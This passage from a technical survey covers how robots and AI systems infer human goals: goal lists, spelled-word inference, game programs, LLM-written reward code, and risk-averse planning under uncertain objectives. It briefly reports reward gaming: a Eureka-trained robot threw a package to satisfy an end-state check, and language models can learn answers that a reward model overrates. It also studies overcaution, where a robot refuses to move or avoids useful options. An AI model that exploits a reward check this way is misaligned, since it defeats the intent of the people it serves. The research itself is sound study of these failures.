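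None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 8.5 questions to the reliable speaker and 9.5 to the unreliable one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 12 to each. They were more accurate, at 89.4% and 85.6%, but they spent points on questions whose answers they could have guessed. When the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence instead, GPT-5.1 and Gemini were noticeably less confident with the unreliable speaker, so they had detected the difference but hadn't used it to decide when to ask.

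### What a list of goals leaves out

CLIPS chooses among four gems in the gridworld and among 6 to 12 chores in each household scenario. It can check every hypothesis, so it calculates the posterior over goals under its model without sampling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this approach breaks down as the number of goals, plans and commands grows.

CLIPS also starts with every goal on the list equally likely. This is harmless when researchers choose a gem for the test, but in a household it makes dinner for one as likely as dinner for four, regardless of who lives there. The prior also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. The drinks scenario lists twelve goals, three of which are for wine alone (one, two or three glasses). Extending the wine-alone goals to six glasses would raise their total prior from 25% to 40% without any change in the household's preferences.

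A person may also want something that isn't on the list. For example, an owner serving cake puts out three plates and says, "Could you get the forks?" She doesn't need knives. But every table-setting goal on the list that includes forks also includes the same number of knives, so a helper that is sure she wants forks must be equally sure that she wants knives. It would bring three of each. This way of completing a request helped in the gridworld, where it got the person a second key that they needed, but here it leaves the owner with three knives to put away.

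Her behaviour gives the helper little reason for doubt. CLIPS infers β, which Bobu and colleagues used to detect a missing objective, but putting out plates and asking for forks is a sensible way to begin several of the listed chores. A designer who hears about the unwanted knives can add "plates and forks" to the list. The method in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) generates candidate goals during observation instead of fixing them in advance.

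A longer list of end states still wouldn't help someone who cares how the robot reaches the goal. Suppose the person says, "Bring me the red key, but leave the blue door locked." A command in CLIPS can list only actions that the person or the robot will take, so it can't express the condition about the blue door. The language model would probably match the sentence to "you hand me a red key", and the robot would unlock the blue door if that saved enough steps.

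CLIPS can represent such preferences to a limited extent, because each hypothesis can include action costs as well as a goal. In the gridworld, it uses four sets of costs, which differ in how much effort various actions take the person or the robot. A designer could add a set in which unlocking the blue door has a very high cost. But the four gems and four sets of costs already make 16 combinations, and three optional prohibitions would raise that to 128, each needing its own joint plan. The designer would also have to extend the command language so that people could state the prohibitions.

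## Goals without a fixed list: spelled words and invented games

A list of goals long enough for a real household would take CLIPS too long to check. People infer goals without such a list. If a friend gets up and goes to the kitchen, an observer may guess that the friend wants a snack or a cup of tea, without considering everything else the friend could want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled this ability in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* and tested the model on Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses which word they are spelling. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, which allows between 145 and 807 words depending on the scenario, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's spelling tasks came with a short list of candidates. The observer is given no instruction, so the person's moves are the only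 evidence.

### Proposing words and filtering them

The algorithm keeps a small number of guesses, N. After each move, it does the following.

1. It proposes N new words. A simple statistical model of English spelling completes a partial word that the blocks already form, usually in the tower the person has just added to.
2. It gives each new word a weight.
3. It multiplies the weights of its older guesses by the probability of the latest move.
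4. It draws N guesses from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, which tends to remove implausible words, and merges duplicates.

The weight of a new word is

weight = P(word) × P(moves so far | word) / Q(word)

P(word) is the prior, which depends on how common the word is. The next term comes from planning, as in CLIPS, and is high if the moves lie on short routes to the word. Q(word) is the probability that the first step proposes the word.

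Dividing by Q keeps the proposals from counting as evidence. Suppose "pink" and "think" are equally common and fit the moves equally well, but the spelling model proposes "pink" five times as often. There will be about five copies of "pink" for each copy of "think", but each copy of "pink" will have a fifth of the weight, so the two words will have about the same total weight.

In the paper's example, someone puts an *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the algorithm proposes "pink". The person then puts a *t* on the *p*. This move is improbable for someone spelling "pink", who would have to take the *t* off again, so the weight of "pink" falls sharply, and the last step removes it. The spelling model alone would still favour "pink", because the letters *i*, *n* and *k* are still in place. If the *t* had been sitting on an *h*, moving it to the *p* would make sense for someone spelling "think",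 who needs the *h* first.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed 16 scenarios and recruited 100 people, each of whom watched eight. At several points, participants typed guesses and could remove old ones. A correct guess earned more if it came with fewer wrong ones. The table shows how much each method's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, where 1 means they were identical and 0 means they had no word in common.

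| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposing and filtering, with 2 to 50 guesses | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposing without filtering | 0.30–0.32 |
| Half of the participants compared with the other half | 0.44 |

The algorithm matched people most closely when it kept only two guesses. But the differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings to match the same people's guesses. The scenarios designed to separate the methods are better evidence. When a likely-looking word no longer fit the moves, as with "pink", people and the full algorithm were considerably more accurate than proposals alone. In another scenario, the first moves misleadingly suggested "atom" and "custom", and both people and the two-guess algorithm were slow to drop those words.

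### Goals that never come up

Every word in the algorithm's dictionary has a prior above zero, so all of them are in the hypothesis space. But the algorithm gives a word no probability until it proposes that word, so a goal it never proposes is excluded in practice. Suppose the spelling model proposes a certain word once in a thousand tries. With two tries after each of ten moves, there is a 98% chance that the word never comes up. With fifty tries after each move, the chance is still 61%.

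Better guesses can greatly reduce the amount of searching needed. The spelling model gave the true word an average probability of 0.160 with fifty guesses when it completed a randomly chosen tower, and 0.163 with only two guesses when it completed the tower the person had just added to.

The prior also has a large effect. A prior based on ordinary word frequencies matched people's guesses poorly, and keeping more guesses did not make up for this. The best match came from flattening the frequencies so that a word 10,000 times as common as another started out only ten times as likely. People playing a word game evidently expect rarer words than in conversation.

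A helper of this kind could propose plates and forks without knives, a combination missing from CLIPS's list. But its proposals come from subgoals that usually occur together, so with plates on the table it would propose forks and knives together far more often. If the owner is serving cake and wants no knives, the helper might not propose the right combination.

### Invented games as programs

A spelled word is still a simple goal, because the blocks either spell it at the end or don't. People also set themselves goals with rules and scores. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The dataset contains 98 games, many involving throwing balls or stacking blocks. The researchers left out six games as unclear or underspecified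 and two as too complex to model, so the dataset favours goals that are easy to write down.

They translated each game by hand into a small programming language, which they extended as they met games it couldn't express. A program has a section of *preferences*, which describe what the player should do, and a *scoring* section, which turns them into points. It can also say how to set up the room and when the game ends. A throwing game adapted from the paper's examples looks like this:

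```
(:constraints
  (preference ballInBin
    (exists (?d - dodgeball ?bin - hexagonal_bin)
      (then
        (once (and (agent_holds ?d) (on rug agent)))
        (hold (and (in_motion ?d) (not (agent_holds ?d))))
        (once (and (in ?bin ?d) (not (in_motion ?d))))))))
(:terminal (>= (total-score) 50))
(:scoring (* 5 (count ballInBin)))
```

The word `then` means that the steps must follow one another without gaps. In the first step, the player stands on the rug holding a ball. The ball then moves without the player touching it, for as many steps as it takes, and finally lies still in the bin. Each success earns five points, and the game ends at 50 points.

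The `then` part is close to temporal logic, with `once` working like "next" and `hold` like "until". Unlike a formula, the program also counts how often the steps occur. Abel and Ho list such programs among the notations that express more than a Markov reward can.

Davidson and colleagues checked their translations by running the programs on recordings of people in the room. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own game as translated, and 56 satisfied every part. A player who never got the ball into the bin would fail this check even if the translation were perfect. The check also can't show that the programs are complete, because a player could pass it even if the translation had dropped a rule.

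### A program for the household robot

The instruction "Water the plants, then lock the door, and stay off the rug" could become the following Python function, which takes a record of the robot's behaviour and returns a score.

```
def score(record):
    watered = set()
    for step in record:
        if step.on_rug:
            return 0
        if step.locks_door:
            return 1 if watered == ALL_PLANTS else 0
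        watered.update(step.plants_watered)
    return 0
```

This gives the same result as the reward machine for the sentence, and it is easy to extend. Suppose the owner says, "Water as many plants as you can, then lock up, and stay off the rug." The designer can change the line after `step.locks_door` to `return len(watered)`, and a robot that waters seven of nine plants then scores 7. A formula that requires all nine plants would be false whether the robot watered eight or none. The program computes the number of watered plants from the record, while a weighted sum could use that number if the designer had supplied it as a feature.

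Someone still has to decide what to count. The game language has several counting operators, and they disagree about simple cases:

| Plants watered, in order | Every watering (`count`) | Each plant once (`count-once-per-objects`) | At least one watering (`count-once`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern, fern, fern | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fern, ivy, fern | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fern, ivy, palm | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An owner who says "a point for every plant you water" probably means the second operator. If the robot only sees the last row with a score of 3, it can't tell the second operator from the first. If it picks the first, it may overwater the fern.

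### A model that invents games

Most grammatical programs are not goals that anyone would have. A program can require the player to hold a ball, then a block to be on the desk, then a bin to be upside down. Davidson and colleagues therefore trained a *fitness function* to score how much a program resembles the games people invent. The score f is a weighted sum, like the reward in the flight model, but its 89 features describe the program itself. They include how typical its structure is, whether it uses every variable it defines, and whether players ever managed what it asks for. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar. Training minimized

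−log [exp(f(real)) / (exp(f(real)) + Σ exp(f(damaged)))]

which is small when the real game scores well above the damaged ones.

To generate new games, they used a *quality-diversity* search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. It keeps an archive of 2,000 cells. A game's cell depends on the number of preferences it has, whether it needs a setup, and which of nine typical activities its preferences resemble. The search repeatedly picks a game from the archive and changes it at random. The new game enters its cell if the cell is empty or holds a less fit game. The archive starts without any human games.

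The search filled every cell, and half of the resulting games scored higher than the median human game. Drawing programs directly from the grammar worked far worse. Only 11 of 6,144,000 draws passed a basic check for coherence, although the full search considered the same number of candidates.

Another 100 people then rated games on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Human games | Generated games in the same cells | Generated games in cells without a human game |
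|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

None of the differences between the first two columns was statistically significant. But human games occupy only 47 of the 2,000 cells, so the games in the last column are more typical of what the model produces. Their scores would probably be lower if the researchers hadn't dropped the ten least fit games. Raters also agreed little with one another. They read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, which may be why even the human games scored only 2.81 for being human-like.

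Davidson and colleagues' model generates goals rather than inferring them from instructions. For inference, it offers a large space of candidate goals and a way to tell likely ones from unlikely ones. The researchers propose using goal programs as a prior for inferring goals from behaviour, but they did not test this. A prior learned from these 98 games would also suit a playroom better than a household, since the fitness function gives its highest scores to simple ball-throwing games.

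### From conversation to goals

Some systems do start from language. *GOOD*, the method in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), proposes and filters goals during a conversation. A language model adds candidate goals as the person talks, then compares pairs against the transcript. Each goal's wins and losses give an estimate of how often it would win. Eight wins and one loss give an estimate of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while one win and no losses give 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24. GOOD treats a goal as settled when the estimate is high and the uncertainty is low. These estimates measure how often a language model prefers a goal, not how likely a person with that goal would be to say those words, so they are not a posterior in the usual sense.

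*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) keeps Bayesian inference but has a language model write the hypothesis space. Given a situation, observations and questions in ordinary language, the language model writes a *probabilistic program*, which describes uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. Each observation becomes a condition on the program, each question becomes a query, and Bayesian inference computes the answers. The method is for reasoning in general, but a robot could use it to infer what its owner wants. A designer would not have to foresee the dog, but the language model might also leave it out.

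Two related systems learn programs from behaviour without instructions. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model proposes Python programs that describe a person's behaviour, and the system uses Bayes' rule to reweight them by how well they predict the person's actions. These programs are scripts for behaviour, so the system needs no planner, but a script such as "water the plants, then lock the door" doesn't specify the person's goal. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to search for reward functions that explain expert demonstrations. It argues that code suits rewards because a reward is often far simpler to write than the behaviour that maximizes it.

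### Reward code written from instructions

Other systems turn an instruction directly into reward code and train a robot on it. The best known is Eureka, from 2023, in which GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and writes several reward functions in Python. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each, and GPT-4 revises the best one using training statistics. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka matched human experts in 83% of 29 environments. But *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka relies on an existing fitness function to measure performance. Someone had therefore already written down much of the objective, as in the ARM-FM experiments.

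In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced that function with a model that evaluates videos of the robot. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, then GPT-5 scores every subtask from the videos and revises both the subtasks and the code. This process runs five times. The table compares their system, RDA, with Eureka running on the same model and with detailed rewards that people wrote for the benchmarks. "Follows" is a rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the behaviour matched the instruction.

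| Method | 12 tabletop tasks: follows | Success | 4 humanoid tasks: follows | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Rewards written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka reached the required end state slightly more often but followed the instructions much less well. One instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact and push it to a target. Eureka's robot threw the package instead, which a test that checks only where the package ends up can't detect.

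RDA's robot also went wrong at first, leaning its torso on the package to move it. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code to multiply the reward for forward motion by the contact value of whichever hand was touching less. The rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the five rounds. But the instruction mentions only contact, so a robot leaning on the package was arguably already following it. The requirement to use hands came from GPT-5's own list of subtasks. It was a sensible addition, since most people would probably picture someone pushing a package with both hands, but it came from the language model's prior.

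GPT-4.1 rated behaviour that another OpenAI model had shaped, and the same assumptions about how to push a package may well have influenced both the behaviour and the ratings. Human ratings would be more convincing. Like ARM-FM, RDA returns a single answer, not a posterior.

### What a larger space costs

Each reward function that RDA tries requires a full training run. It tries four candidates per round for the tabletop tasks and eight for the humanoid ones, so five rounds take 20 or 40 runs for a single instruction. Using fewer candidates would worsen the results. On two of the tasks, Lee and colleagues found that going from one candidate per round to eight raised the average success rate from 0.20 to 1.00 and the rating for following the instruction from 0.46 to 0.84.

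A large space also contains many programs that fit the same evidence. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, study this problem for Python functions in general, where infinitely many programs fit any finite set of input-output pairs. The evidence here is pairs rather than instructions, but a goal program is also a function, which takes a record of behaviour and returns a score. The algorithm samples programs from a language model and groups those that agree on a set of test inputs. It then requests the correct output for the input that should best narrow down the groups, and stops when one group has more than half of the probability.

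Suppose the group containing the right program starts with probability p, and each answer is certain to provide at least γ bits of information. The number of questions is then at most

(1/γ) × log₂(1/2p) + 1

rounded down. If γ is 1, a starting probability of 1 in 1,024 needs at most 10 questions, and 1 in 1,048,576 needs at most 20. Making the right program a thousand times less likely adds only ten questions.

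The algorithm can stop and return a wrong program if that program's group had a higher prior and fits every answer. This was common in tests on 1,114 functions, because the group the language models favoured at the start was right far less often than its probability implied. In other cases, the samples didn't include the right program. The algorithm still raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model that chose its own questions, although it did worse with one of the six models. The best accuracy was 41.5%. All six models were small, and current large ones would probably write the right program more often.

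A common way to choose among programs that fit equally well is a *simplicity prior*, which gives shorter programs more probability. In one version, each extra bit of length halves the prior. Suppose a robot has to choose between "one point per plant" and "one point per plant, up to six", and the limit adds eight bits. The program without the limit starts out 256 times as likely. If the home has only five plants, the two programs' scores match on every record, so the odds stay at 256 to 1 however many examples the owner provides. The robot will assign a very high probability to there being no limit, entirely because of the prior.

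Chan and Cotterell use a standard result that gives some support to trusting programs with a high prior. If a program with prior probability p₀ agrees with the target on N randomly chosen inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs is at most

(ln(1/p₀) + ln(1/δ)) / N

With 256 inputs and δ = 0.05, the limit is 3.9% for a program with a prior of 1 in 1,024 and 6.6% for one with a prior of 1 in 1,048,576. The result holds for any prior chosen in advance, so the limit is lower for programs the designer considered more likely, whether or not they are short.

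A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the game language, "one point for each different plant" takes a single operator, just like "one point for each watering". In a language without that operator, the first program would need extra code to record which plants it had already counted, so a simplicity prior would favour counting every watering.

The basic vocabulary still limits which goals can be expressed, as it did for temporal logic. The game language has no term for a watered plant or a sleeping dog, and the code that Eureka and RDA write can protect the dog only if the simulator includes a dog.

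Some goals are hard to write as a program in any vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues give the example of wanting to do well in school and suggest that such a goal might correspond to a distribution over programs. "Keep the place nice" would pose the same problem for a household robot, since two owners could mean different things by it.

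## Acting while several objectives remain possible: lava and table setting

A robot told to "keep the place nice" may have to act while several objectives remain plausible. CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the remaining goals, which works well when a mistake is minor, such as fetching the wrong key. But an action with a low expected cost can still carry a small chance of disaster, and some planners deliberately give that chance more weight.

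### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her reward function favours short routes and penalizes grass. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

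The evidence in this case is neither an instruction nor a demonstration but a reward function that someone wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a clue to the true objective, which the robot should interpret in the light of the environment Alice had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w the true weights and M that environment. Then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ in M. This is Boltzmann choice with reward functions as the options: Alice tends to write one that produces good behaviour in M, as judged by her true objective. Bayes' rule gives

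P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written.

In an invented example, M has two routes to the target, eight steps on dirt or four on grass, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. Alice can write a reward function that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the dirt function. If she dislikes grass enough to subtract another 2 for each step on it, the dirt route is worth −8 to her and the grass route −12. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth −8 and −4. With β = 0.5, she would write the dirt function with probability 0.88 if she dislikes grass and 0.12 if she doesn't mind it, so her choice is good evidence that she dislikes it.

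The reward function Alice writes is no evidence about the lava weight, because neither route contains lava. Whichever function she writes, the lava weight is multiplied by zero and drops out of the calculation. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is identical to the prior, even if Alice's file contains a number for lava.

The exact calculation is impractical because Z(w) requires a separate plan for every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One estimates Z(w) from a random sample of reward functions. The other finds the behaviour that w̃ produces in M, treats it as β demonstrations by Alice, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

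### Planning for the worst candidate

A robot that maximizes average reward gains little from this uncertainty. With linear rewards, averaging over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights. If the lava weight is equally likely to be +5 or −5, its average is zero, and the robot treats lava as ordinary ground.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw several samples of the reward weights from the posterior, score each trajectory by its lowest reward under any sample, and choose the trajectory with the highest score. A stricter version, which takes the lowest reward separately at every step, was more robust because a single sample rarely contains a bad value for every kind of terrain.

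Either version needs a common baseline for the rewards. Suppose plan A scores 3 and plan B scores 1 under one set of weights, while A scores 2 and B scores 4 under another. The worst cases are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the robot picks A. Subtracting 3 from both scores under the second set gives −1 for A and 1 for B. B still scores two points higher under that set, so neither objective has changed, but the worst cases are now −1 for A and 1 for B, and the robot picks B.

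The designer therefore has to choose what scores zero. If the starting position scores zero under every set of weights, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If typical behaviour in the training environment scores zero, the robot tends to do something familiar. In a preliminary comparison, giving typical behaviour a score of zero worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps apart from the lava.

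The main experiments used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, and lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. It headed for a target that both sensors identified.

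In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava, because many of the reward functions that fitted Alice's also gave those unfamiliar measurements a low value. Both robots did worse when the designer first ran the measurements through a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements. The researchers simulated the designer throughout, so the experiments don't test whether real engineers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

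### How much of the bad news to count

Planning for the worst case gives a one-in-a-million hypothesis as much influence as a likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a measure from finance that takes probability into account. For a plan's reward X and a level α such as 0.9, the *value at risk* is the highest reward that the plan reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst 1 − α share of the probability. For a finite list of hypotheses,

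CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E(max(0, σ − X)) / (1 − α)]

Suppose a vacuuming robot finds a patterned patch of floor it has never seen. The owner may not mind the robot crossing it (probability 0.92), may mildly dislike it (0.05), or may consider the patch irreplaceable (0.03). The robot can cross the patch or take a detour. The comparison of these two plans below uses invented rewards and α = 0.9.

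| Plan | Doesn't mind | Mild dislike | Irreplaceable | Average | Value at risk | CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 2 | −60 | 7.5 | 10 | −15 | −60 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst tenth of the probability for crossing consists of 0.03 at −60, 0.05 at 2 and 0.02 at 10. These contribute −1.5 in total, which divided by 0.1 gives the CVaR of −15. Crossing scores better than the detour on the average, and also on value at risk, because that measure ignores how bad the worst 8% of outcomes are. The detour scores better on CVaR and in the worst case. If the chance that the patch is irreplaceable fell to 0.1%, and the owner probably didn't mind, the CVaR of crossing would rise to 5.3. A robot using CVaR would then cross, but a worst-case planner would still take the detour.

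Brown and colleagues maximize a blend, λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR. In the original example, the robot crosses only if λ is above 0.89. They let the user choose λ, since a car should be more careful around a strange object on the road than a vacuum cleaner on a strange floor. In their factory example, the cost of leaving an ageing machine alone is usually low but occasionally very high. The plan with the best average never replaces parts, while the most cautious plan replaces them sometimes in middle-aged machines and always in the oldest.

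The choice of baseline also affects which plan the robot chooses. In one of their grid tests, a single demonstration crosses only white squares, and the robot must decide whether to take a shortcut over red ones. The plan with the highest CVaR cuts through one red square, because white squares are also penalized under some hypotheses, which makes a long walk over them risky. When the researchers measure reward relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious plan avoids red entirely.

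The original method needs a known environment with a limited number of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to continuous movement. In one experiment, a reward for a simulated arm was inferred from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered one region of the table. The posterior weight on that region ranged from −1 to +1, with a slightly positive average. In new layouts, an arm that maximized average reward spent 13.5 of its 200 steps in the region, while the cautious arm spent 1.7 steps there and slightly longer at the target (102 steps against 94.5).

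These averages come from only three training runs, and individual episodes varied widely. Extreme caution also made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained on CVaR alone did worse than a slightly less cautious one, even when measured by CVaR.

Similar methods now appear in language-model training, where developers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's judgments to score answers. A language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so some developers train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. They may use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

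cautious reward = −c × ln E[exp(−r / c)]

A very large c gives the average, and as c approaches zero the result approaches the lowest score. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2c). Crossing the patterned floor is worth 6.6 with c = 100 and −3.7 with c = 20, so the robot switches to the detour at some c between 20 and 100. The variance version can be too pessimistic when the uncertainty is skewed. With c = 1, it values crossing at −64.5, lower than the value of −60 under the worst hypothesis.

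Hahami and colleagues offer a derivation but no new experiments. They cite earlier work in which using the lowest score worked less well than using the average when there were few reward models or the models made similar mistakes. Other recent methods apply the same ideas to different decisions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the answer whose estimated reward has the highest lower confidence bound, and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior that changes as the system learns.

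### Four ways to satisfy a belief about formulas

Temporal-logic formulas are true or false of an execution, so a planner needs a way to turn a belief about formulas into a reward. In their work on planning with uncertain specifications, Shah and colleagues define four such rewards. They illustrate the differences with a two-formula example, which they later retold with tableware. Both formulas require the bowl to go on the table and forbid the fork from ever going there. The stricter one, which has probability 0.3, also requires the plate to go down before the bowl, and the looser one has probability 0.7.

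| Criterion | Reward for an execution | Plate, then bowl | Bowl without the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 if it satisfies the most probable formula, otherwise −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | Number of formulas satisfied minus number violated | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum regret | Probability of the formulas satisfied minus probability of those violated | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | As for minimum regret, but using only the most probable formulas, added until they total at least 1 − δ | 0.7 | 0.7 |

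The 0.4 is 0.7 − 0.3. Under minimum regret or maximum coverage, the robot puts the plate down first, which satisfies both formulas. Under the other two criteria, it earns no extra reward by doing so, because the reward depends only on the looser formula. With δ = 0.1, the chance-constrained criterion would keep both formulas and give the same rewards as minimum regret.

Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations. They prefer maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert and the aim is to satisfy as many experts as possible. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas have most of the probability.

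The name "minimum regret" is misleading because the criterion maximizes expected satisfaction, giving an execution a reward of 2p − 1 if it satisfies the true formula with probability p. Regret usually means the loss compared with the best plan for the true objective. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, without using probabilities. Their criterion picks the detour around the patterned floor, because crossing could score 65 points less than the detour, while the detour could score at most 5 less than crossing.

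The difference matters most when the formulas conflict. In another example from Shah and colleagues, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 each require a visit to a different corner and forbid a third corner. The remaining formula, with probability 0.8, requires a visit to that third corner. Their minimum-regret robot goes to the third corner and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Their maximum-coverage robot visits the other two corners, because that satisfies two of the three formulas. A robot that minimized its largest expected regret would choose between these two plans with equal probability, even though the remaining formula has a probability of 0.8.

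### From 25 formulas to one machine

To plan with a belief over formulas, Shah and colleagues compile it into a single reward machine. Each formula sets obligations that change as the robot works. Once the plate is down, for example, the stricter formula requires only what the looser one does. Each state of the machine records what remains of every formula, and the machine gives the reward when every formula has reached an end state.

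The two tableware formulas have four and three states, which makes twelve combinations, but the robot can reach only five. For instance, it can't satisfy the stricter formula while violating the looser one. This reduction is important because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. For the dinner table, the combined machine for the 25 formulas in the posterior had 3,025 states. Pairing these with the 256 possible arrangements of eight pieces gave 774,400 states for Q-learning. Updating the values for every machine state after each action, as reward machines allow, made learning faster and more consistent.

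The two plates and the bowl must be placed in a required order, which leaves 6,720 valid orders for the eight pieces. The researchers trained policies for every criterion except maximum coverage, using two values of δ for the chance-constrained criterion, and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Runs that broke a constraint | Distinct orders |
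|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true orderings, and the policy that relied on it broke a constraint about half the time, roughly as often as if it chose at random which of two pieces to place first. The policy produced 10,215 distinct orders, many of which must have been invalid, since only 6,720 valid orders exist. In 20 runs per policy on a real robot arm, this policy failed 8 times and the others never failed.

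Planning with all 25 formulas was the safest option but left the robot with the fewest ways to set the table. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their later work on interactive training that a robot that tries to satisfy every formula also obeys rules the teacher never intended. These extra rules are harmless if any valid order will do, but they would be inconvenient if the owner asked for the glasses first and one of the rules required them to go last.

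The chance-constrained results suggest that most of this loss is avoidable. Planning with four formulas gave more than twice as many orders as planning with 25, with only two more failures in 20,000 runs. With δ = 0.3, the robot planned with only the top three formulas, and the true one ranked fourth. At least one of the second and third formulas almost certainly contained the ordering that the first lacked. A robot can therefore act correctly without having the true objective on its list, as long as the objectives on the list together require the correct behaviour.

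### When caution fails

Each of these planners protects only against the objectives it considers. If no hypothesis mentions the dog, driving into it doesn't change the reward under the best, average or worst hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their robot avoided lava without a lava feature because the lava produced unfamiliar raw measurements. A sleeping dog might also produce unfamiliar camera data, but a program that labels the whole area "rug" would discard that information.

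The planner can also miss an objective that is in the posterior. If a disastrous objective has a probability of 2% and the planner draws 50 samples, it has a 36% chance of never drawing that objective. Overconfident inference causes similar trouble, because if a habit of placing the fork first has made a false rule look nearly certain, a cautious planner will enforce the rule rather than doubt it. Hahami and colleagues make the corresponding point about reward models, that penalizing uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty tracks the actual uncertainty.

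Too much caution can also prevent useful action. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will avoid lava, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it will also avoid a giant pot of gold. If the baseline is its starting position, it may not move at all. The conflicting corner formulas can prevent action for a different reason. Every execution, including doing nothing, violates at least one of them, so a planner that ranked single executions by their worst case would score them all −1 and have no reason to prefer any of them.

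Often the robot can ask. In the patterned-floor example, a robot that first learned what the owner wanted would cross if the owner didn't mind and take the detour otherwise, for an average of 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 5 = 9.6. Without asking, it averages 7.5 by crossing and 5 by taking the detour. Asking therefore adds up to 2.1 points for a robot that would otherwise cross and up to 4.6 for one that would otherwise take the detour. Cautious robots have more to gain from asking, at least when someone is there to answer.

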